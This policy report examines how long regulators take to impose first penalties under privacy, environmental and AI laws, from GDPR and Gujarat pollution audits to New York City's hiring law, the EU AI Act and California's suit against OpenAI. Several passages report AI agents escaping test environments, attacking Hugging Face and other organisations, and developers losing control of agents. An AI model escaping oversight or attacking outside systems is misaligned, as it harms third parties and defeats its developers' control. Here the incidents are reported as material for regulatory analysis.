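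This supports the view that the authority matters, but doesn't show why. The model doesn't include budget or staff, so the country variable captures everything that differs between authorities, including which companies have their offices there. The sample contains only cases that ended in a fine, so it can't show how often or how quickly authorities fine.

The estimates are also fragile. *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020), a shorter version with 154 decisions, reported that the cited articles alone explained 44% of the variation. Most of that disappeared when the sample nearly doubled, though only the later figure appears to adjust for the number of variables. The longer paper reports an average prediction error of less than ten euros, which can't be right because the model predicts the logarithm of the fine. The shorter version reports errors of 1.3 to 1.5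 on that scale, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about four.

The survey of 18 authorities gives more direct evidence on funding. For 15 of them, it compares declared policy with conduct in 2019 and 2020, measured by the share of complaints investigated and the share of enforcement decisions that were fines. The correlation between staff per complaint and the share of complaints investigated was only 0.17. But with 15 authorities, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, a range that includes both no effect and a large one.

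The author used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a small-sample method for finding combinations of conditions that nearly always accompany an outcome. Five authorities (Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia) reported having too little money and few technical experts. They declared ambitious policies, but the author found that they investigated and fined little. This suggests that a shortage of money blocks enforcement even when an authority has decided to be strict.

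The finding is uncertain for two reasons. The method sorts 18 authorities into 16 possible combinations of four conditions, and changing a threshold, such as the six technical experts that mark the midpoint between low and high expertise, could move an authority to a different combination. The draft also lists Slovakia among the authorities that fined little, but elsewhere places it in the group with the highest rates of both investigations and fines. Without Slovakia, the finding depends on four authorities.

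An authority's source of funding may matter more than the size of its budget. According to the same draft, fines help to fund the authorities of Bulgaria, Slovakia and Hamburg. Bulgaria's authority described its policy as mild, but it opened investigations into 74% of complaints, and fines made up 77% of its enforcement decisions, the highest share in the sample. Slovakia and Bulgaria also hold the top two places in noyb's ranking of about thirty countries by the share of cases that end in a fine. The match is striking, although authorities outside the survey may also receive money from fines. This funding may also explain why Slovakia's fines are so numerous and so small, since an authority that depends on fines does best with many easy cases.

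Yearly comparisons of budgets with fines are nearly useless, because one case can reverse them. In 2023 the Dutch authority had a budget of almost €37 million and issued €1.98 million in fines, which noyb presents as a loss to the state. In 2024 it fined Uber €290 million, nearly eight times its 2023 budget. Some authorities' budgets rose by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024, but cases take years, so most of the effect on decisions would appear only from about 2024 on.

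### Two trials with polluting factories

Environmental economists have run the kind of experiments on enforcement that technology law lacks. They ran the most useful ones with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

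Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 factories that had to hire a private audit firm in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements and a modest profit.
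3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Audits often cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors probably did not take them.

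Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The factories then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites.

Gujarat's regulator had new information, but the law and the penalties were the same. Factories could expect the regulator to act on this information because it often punishes when it has evidence, and it can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The 2016–2017 audits gave OCR similar information about more than 70 organisations, but almost none of them had any reason to expect a penalty.

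The trial tested its four changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements or bonuses mattered most. Comparisons between the two years suggest the bonuses had a separate effect, but those comparisons were not randomised. It is also easier to measure smoke than to determine whether a company has a lawful reason to use somebody's data.

The second trial tested whether more inspections help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary by the MIT-based research network J-PAL, reports that 481 of the 960 factories received extra inspections and 479 did not. Each factory in the first group was guaranteed one inspection early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The inspectors did not choose which factories received these extra visits.

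In the trial, inspections more than doubled, and so did citations for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator found no more of the extreme polluters than before, and average pollution barely fell. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute this to how the regulator chose its ordinary inspections. Half of the factories got fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. In simulations from a model fitted to the trial, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number made at random, though this estimate is less certain than the trial's direct results.

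The two trials suggest that a budget is better spent on honest measurements, which cut pollution, than on more random visits, which added little because the regulator already knew roughly where to look. Duflo and colleagues also conclude from the inspection trial that the regulator had poor information about emissions and that better monitoring would help.

### What one penalty does to other companies

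Most organisations under a law will never be fined, so a fine matters more for its effect on the others than on the company that pays. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine in a state cut the rate of violations there by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as the effect on the mill that paid. Non-monetary sanctions, such as formal warnings, had no detectable effect.

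The fines were not assigned at random, so some other change in a state may have caused part of the fall. Pulp mills are also few, large and used to regular inspection, and their managers probably follow what happens to competitors, whereas a dentist in Maryland is unlikely to hear about a fine on a dentist in Oregon.

Publicity can fill that gap. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 2009. Its regional offices issued a press release whenever a penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies just above and just below the cut-off had committed much the same violations, so the press release was the main difference between them. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that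 OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between paper mills, though it applies only to penalties near the cut-off.

Larger penalties seem to matter less than these two results suggest. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford 2002) found that violations fell after US penalties for hazardous waste violations rose sharply in 1991, but by less than one would expect from the size of the increase. OCR's history is consistent with this, since higher caps changed the size of its payments more than their number.

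A legislature can also make fines mandatory. Since 2000, California has required its water regulators to impose at least $3,000 for each serious violation of a discharge limit. A mandatory minimum stops a regulator from closing every case with advice. But it also prevents the regulator from using its judgement, which proved valuable in the Gujarat inspections, and a regulator with a fixed staff may have to spend time on small violations that it would sensibly have ignored.

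The evidence on whether GDPR fines influence other companies is weaker. After France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, visits by EU users to 1,104 websites fell by 5.1% relative to visits by non-EU users of the same sites, according to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*. The fall was no larger in France than elsewhere in the EU. This might mean that one authority's fine made the law more credible across Europe, but traffic was already falling before the fine, and fewer visits do not show that sites obeyed the law.

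Cookie banners are a better measure of conduct. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after noyb's complaints against 500 sites. Banners that site owners had built themselves improved at about the same time as those from software suppliers, so the owners seem to have responded to the pressure, while the suppliers showed little response to the regulators. But in 2024, 55% of banners from the supplier Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 27% of home-made banners and 13% of those from another product, Cookies Consent. A regulator that persuaded a few suppliers to change their default settings could probably improve thousands of sites at once.

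### Ranking the conditions

A condition can speed up the regulator or improve companies' behaviour without doing both, so the table shows the two effects separately. It lists the conditions from best to least supported.

| Condition | Does it affect how soon a regulator fines? | Does it affect companies' conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection channel | Probably: it fits the seven laws, and breach reports produce most of OCR's money | Yes: randomised trial of auditors |
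| Penalty powers ready | Yes, when they are missing; having them is not enough | Probably: fines moved paper mills |
| Advice-first policy | Probably: it fits the five laws with an active regulator | Probably: warnings did not move paper mills |
| Number of independent enforcers | Possibly: Illinois sued before Texas | Possibly: noyb's complaints changed banners |
| Budget per regulated party | Unclear: small, inconsistent studies | Depends on use: random inspections did little |
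| Economic ties to the industry | Unknown: one country | Yes for auditors, unknown for governments |
| Exposure to appeal | Little effect on the first fine, a large one on payment | Possibly: courts can suspend orders |

The detection channel comes first because it is the only condition supported by both a randomised trial and a pattern across the technology laws. However, the trial was run on factories, and its findings may not apply to privacy or software if violations there can't be measured as reliably as pollution.

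Penalty powers rank second because of the cases where they came late. HIPAA's Enforcement Rule arrived 35 months late and Slovenia's GDPR powers almost five years late, and in both cases the regulator could not impose fines under the rule until then. Having the power does not guarantee prompt enforcement, though, since Texas left its power unused for two decades.

An advice-first policy delays the first penalty by design, so the harder question is whether advice alone works. The paper mills suggest that it doesn't, as do French cookie banners, which improved after a penalty but not after a recommendation. Cross-border GDPR enforcement has still relied heavily on mild measures. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), an ICCL report, found that 64% of the 159 measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were reprimands, and it counted only 28 fines.

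The evidence that the number of enforcers matters comes mostly from comparing Illinois with Texas, and also from the record of noyb, which can file complaints but cannot impose fines. Small budgets probably do slow large investigations, but the available studies are too small to measure the effect, and authorities differ in many ways besides budget.

Economic ties are hard to place in the ranking because the evidence is much stronger for individual auditors than for governments. Excellent evidence shows that depending on a client corrupts an auditor's enforcement, and Congress had reached the same conclusion about steamboat inspectors by 1852. For governments, Ireland is the only example here, and researchers can't test the effect by randomly assigning the headquarters of companies like Google to different countries.

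Exposure to appeal ranks last among the causes of slow first fines, although it largely explains why Ireland has collected so little of the money it has fined companies. Companies fight hardest when a fine threatens their main source of income. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the largest GDPR fines concern advertising consent and international transfers, not security breaches. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) argues that fear of such appeals, along with limited staff and slow courts, helps to explain why authorities have left the online advertising market largely alone. If so, the prospect of appeal also keeps authorities from opening some cases, and a list of fines would not show this.

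The ranking treats the conditions one at a time, but detection and penalties do little without each other. The Texas attorney general had the power to fine but found no cases for twenty years, while OCR's 2016–2017 auditors found many cases and penalised almost none. Someone who looked only at the power to fine in Texas, or only at detection at OCR, would wrongly conclude that the condition does not matter.

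## The enforcement record of AI laws so far

The oldest AI law with an enforcement history worth studying, a New York City law on hiring software, has been in force for only three years and five months, and some of the broadest rules have not reached their compliance dates. Several legislatures and governments have also delayed fines until some time after the duties begin.

| Law | Duties begin | Fines possible from |
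|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (hiring software) | 5 July 2023 | 5 July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 (largest AI developers) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |
| New York State, RAISE Act (largest AI developers) | January 2027 | January 2027 |
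| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | the same dates |

The EU's AI law deliberately delays enforcement for general-purpose models by at least about a year, and South Korea's does the same for everyone it covers, so even a determined regulator can't act sooner. HIPAA had a longer gap of 35 months, but only because HHS was late with its Enforcement Rule.

### New York City's hiring law

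Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score, rank or classify job candidates. An independent auditor must test the software for bias by sex and race every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500.

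The city enacted the law in late 2021, and DCWP postponed the start twice while it wrote the detailed rules. But DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), a notice that covered hiring software as well as foie gras and cinema captions, put a penalty schedule in place on 5 August 2022, eleven months before enforcement began. DCWP therefore started with a penalty procedure, which OCR lacked in 2003.

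Researchers tested compliance almost at once. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents from 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance* (2024). The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

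| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The count of notices is probably too low, because an employer may send the notice after somebody applies. Audit reports have to be public, but the study does not treat the 5% rate as evidence of widespread noncompliance. Companies judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing report does not prove a violation. The same problem would affect any law that leaves that judgment to companies.

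Under DCWP's rules, hiring software falls within the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two companies buy the same program. The first bases 40% of its decision on the program's score, 30% on the interview and 30% on references, so it needs an audit because the score has the most weight. The second gives the score and the interview 35% each and references 30%. If it never lets the score overrule its recruiters, it needs no audit, although the program may be just as biased. If neither company posts an audit on its website, an applicant can't tell which one is breaking the law, because the weights appear only in the companies' internal procedures.

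*Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but can never establish that it did not. Among the 267 employers with jobs in the city, the compliance rate would be 100% if only the 14 that posted reports used covered software, about 10% if half of the 267 used it, and 5% if all of them did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such software elsewhere but had avoided using it for jobs in New York City. Counting fines or searching for audit reports would miss this effect of the law.

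Employers also have a reason to prefer that the law not cover them. US discrimination regulators use a rule of thumb that compares how often an employer selects people from different groups. If a program passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, and a ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid low ratios but requires employers to publish them, which could help anyone who wants to sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the study found were below 0.8. The software may be that even-handed, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that much of the software on the market falls below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

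Public reports have become somewhat more common. *Null Compliance* found 19 within a month of the start, five of them from software vendors, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 by early November 2024. That is still very few for a city of that size, though the scope rule makes it impossible to say how many there should be.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP depended on complaints but received only two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors tested the complaint route by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator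 told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored their applications, let alone how much weight the score carried, so they have little basis for a complaint and a better helpline would not have solved the problem.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP hadn't used its own investigation workbook in its review or asked the city's technology office for help. Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing, and a fair number might not be upheld. A bigger limitation is that the sample left out employers that posted nothing. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so all of them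 had already accepted that the law might apply to them.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found. Those refusals matter more than most of the recommendations it accepted. Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the two law firms that have summarised the findings give the same account.

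*Null Compliance* says that the law gives DCWP no powers to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows such work and that DCWP rarely did it. DCWP's review of the 32 companies suggests that the auditors were right, at least about public documents.

Accounts of the audit describe enforcement actions as rare and name no employer that paid a penalty. If none has paid since, the lag before a first paid penalty under Local Law 144 is already 41 months, even though the penalty schedule was ready the whole time.

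The next two years will offer a rough test of the resources explanation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased DCWP's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to review their hiring software. If penalties follow, it will be hard to tell whether the added resources or the new commissioner caused them, since both changes came in the same year.

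### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring came first. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models (large models that can perform a wide range of tasks) have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

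For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office could discuss these duties with a provider but couldn't compel anything. That changed on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if the independent scientists who advise it raise an alert, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
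3. It can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% limit to that too. A provider can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. These resemble OCR's resolution agreements, but they need not include a payment.

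The AI Office seems likely to begin gently. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and expects them to continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers. The case for talking first is stronger here than it was at OCR, because the rules are new, the subject is difficult, and the office will often need the provider's help to understand a model. The approach should be judged by how the office treats providers that take part in the dialogues but change nothing, a test OCR failed before 2008.

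The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. SaferAI, a French group that campaigns for stricter oversight, estimates that about 35 work on enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. By comparison, OCR had 77 investigators in 2020 for all of American health care. If the AI Office concentrated on ten providers, its compliance and safety teams could assign about seven people to each, which no regulator under HIPAA or the GDPR could match, but each case also takes far more work. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

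The EU AI Office has few companies to oversee, and they are easy to identify. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information, so the office's treatment of Meta will show early on whether it is willing to enforce the rules.

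Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, so a model released in June 2025 must comply about two years later than one released that September.

The earlier EU platform laws give some idea of when a first fine might come. The Commission issued its first fine 13 months after opening its first cases under the Digital Markets Act, and 24 months after under the Digital Services Act. If the AI Office had opened a case on the day it gained its powers, the same intervals would put the first fine between September 2027 and August 2028, or 25 to 36 months after the duties began. That would be quicker than under HIPAA and slower than under COPPA. Political pressure could delay a fine further, since nearly all the leading model providers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act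 in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

An early test of the office's reach came in July 2026, days before its powers took effect. AI agents (systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". The reason may be partly legal. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, but these agents ran on experimental versions, so it is doubtful that the office could fine OpenAI for the attack itself.

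### Europe's delay for high-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives a benefit. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

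The Omnibus left most of the transparency rules unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has generally had to label it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, sound and video they generate, so that duty has applied to them for only a few days.

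National authorities are responsible for much of this work, but many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate theirs, as some missed the equivalent deadline under the Digital Services Act. Anyone with the right software can easily detect a missing mark on a generated image, but a country without a designated authority has no one to act on it. The AI Office's control over general-purpose models avoids this problem, as well as the long disputes between national regulators that occurred under the GDPR.

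### California and the OpenAI lawsuit

California's SB 53 is the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

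California's first big test of AI safety enforcement rests on much older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It doesn't cite SB 53, but prosecutors can use a breach of another statute as evidence of an "unlawful" practice, so SB 53 could still play a part.

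The wording of SB 53 suggests why the state might not want to depend on it. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. A second category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor would have to prove that increase under a statute that no appeals court has interpreted, whereas the Unfair Competition Law has decades of case law.

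According to the state's complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards for its experiments, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. OpenAI disputes how the state has presented the matter. Its spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

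Bonta's office moved quickly. It announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued within about four months of the attack. OCR has often needed more than five years to close a case after a breach report. Two of the seven conditions explain much of the difference. The attorney general already had the power to sue, and the victim was a technology company that could detect an intrusion, trace it and complain. If the agents had broken into a small charity's server, there might have been no case.

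Even when a state sues quickly, payment can take years. Texas settled with Meta 29 months after suing over face recognition, and at that pace California's case would settle in April 2029. Investigators also seem to have had trouble getting information. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, but the company says it has engaged constructively.

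The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the suit names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every user misled by a false safety promise, a million such users would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants the profits from the alleged violations and, perhaps more importantly, court orders on how OpenAI tests its models.

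Florida took a similar route five months earlier. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, under a consumer protection statute and general rules about negligence, defective products and nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Both states followed the example of the Federal Trade Commission, which brought children's privacy cases under its general powers before COPPA's rule existed.

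### Other American laws

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and covers developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services. The revenue threshold avoids part of the problem with Local Law 144, because revenue is recorded in a company's accounts and doesn't depend on how the company describes its own decisions.

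Other states have delayed their laws or left the details for later. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions in May 2024, but in August 2025 the legislature moved its start from February to June 2026. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify staff, but as of June the state agency responsible for specifying how had postponed its rules (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Without an official description of a valid notice, an early fine would be hard to defend. Connecticut's new law, due in October 2027, keeps the notices from Local Law 144 but drops the bias audit.

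Companies have also begun to challenge AI laws before any regulator enforces them. At the end of 2025, Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which was about to take effect and requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The National Law Review reports that xAI wants a permanent injunction to protect what it regards as valuable information. Such a suit can delay a regulator's first case by years.

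The federal government poses a larger threat to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed freeze on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but a company that expects federal help has another reason to delay spending on compliance. Congress could override the state laws by statute. A comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still pending there in mid-November 2026.

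Meanwhile, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six large companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Missing a deadline breaks no law and carries no penalty. A state could still sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, much as California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

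### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to label AI-generated content, to take extra care with AI in areas such as health and hiring, and to manage the risks of the most powerful models. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, also promotes the industry it regulates.

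With fines that small, the length of the grace period hardly affects deterrence for a large company. It matters more to start-ups, for which $20,000 is a significant expense and which have the most trouble working out what the law requires.

### The seven conditions in the AI laws

The table uses the same scheme as the one for older laws. A question mark means that the law is too new, or too little is known about its enforcer, to make a judgement. The Colorado row describes the law as the state passed it in 2024.

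| Law | Ample budget per party | Powers ready | Violations easy to find | Several enforcers | No advice-first policy | Weak ties to industry | Little exposure to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | no | yes | no | no | ? | yes | yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | partly | no | partly | no | no | partly | partly |
| California, SB 53 | ? | yes | partly | no | ? | no | no |
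| New York State, RAISE Act | ? | yes | partly | no | ? | yes | no |
| Colorado, 2024 law | ? | yes | partly | no | ? | yes | ? |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | ? | no | partly | no | no | no | yes |

The EU is only partly independent of the mostly American AI providers. Its economic ties to them are weak, but it is exposed to pressure from their government. California has stronger economic ties, because many of the companies that SB 53 covers have their head offices there and pay state taxes. The suit against OpenAI is evidence that such ties don't always prevent action.

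Each of the six laws leaves penalties to a single enforcer, and none gives the public a right to sue. Illinois's biometric law went unused for years until private lawyers began suing under it. Lawyers cannot do that with these six laws, but they can still sue under ordinary law, and families have already sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT.

Local Law 144 is the only one of the six with a record long enough to compare with the older laws. It resembles the Texas biometric law in that the enforcer had penalties available but no cases in which to apply them. More inspectors would help only if they could see how employers use their software, which would require questioning employers that have posted nothing.

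On paper, the laws on advanced models give regulators a better way to detect problems, since the EU, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents. HIPAA's breach reports work the same way and lead to most of the money OCR collects. But HIPAA requires a report whenever patient data leaks, whereas SB 53 excludes most losses of control in which nobody is hurt. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and if California's account is right, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

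## When AI safety rules should be passed and take effect

No AI law has produced enough penalties to measure its enforcement lag, so a forecast has to use lags from older laws. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are best suited to such a forecast because fines became possible on a definite date and one central body imposes them.

### Three dates for a first fine

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Adding three observed lags to that month gives three dates:

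| Precedent | Lag | First fine, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | 13 months | September 2027 |
| GDPR, first Irish fine on a large platform | 2 years 7 months | March 2029 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 5 years 3 months | November 2031 |

Providers' duties began a year before the Commission could fine them, so measuring the enforcement lag from the start of those duties would add 12 months to each row. August 2026 is still the better starting point for predicting a date, since the Commission could not fine anyone before then. The same approach gives an earlier date for HIPAA. Its first payment came 28 months after OCR got its final penalty procedure, and 28 months from August 2026 is December 2028. The 2031 date includes OCR's wait for that procedure, a delay the Commission doesn't face.

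The Commission's first moves also point towards the earlier dates. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power. The Commission took about as long to open its first investigations under the Digital Markets Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

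By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. OCR took no comparable action in its first five years.

An investigation can still end without a fine. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption prevents the office from regulating the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the best-known cases could fail, and the first fine would probably be for something simpler, such as a provider's refusal to supply information. The first fine seems most likely to come between late 2027 and late 2028, but it would not show that the Commission can punish a serious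 safety failure as quickly.

Companies may react to a regulation before regulators issue any fines. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously after the Commission sent its first requests for information.

### How far AI may move before then

In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work, saw internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

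If that pace holds, each lag contains more progress than its length in months suggests:

| First fine | Months after August 2026 | Equivalent months at the old pace | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 13 | 26 | 14–38 |
| March 2029 | 31 | 62 | 34–90 |
| November 2031 | 63 | 126 | 69–183 |

On the central estimate, by the time a regulator as slow as the Irish authority issued its first big fine, AI would have made as much progress as it would in five years at the earlier rate.

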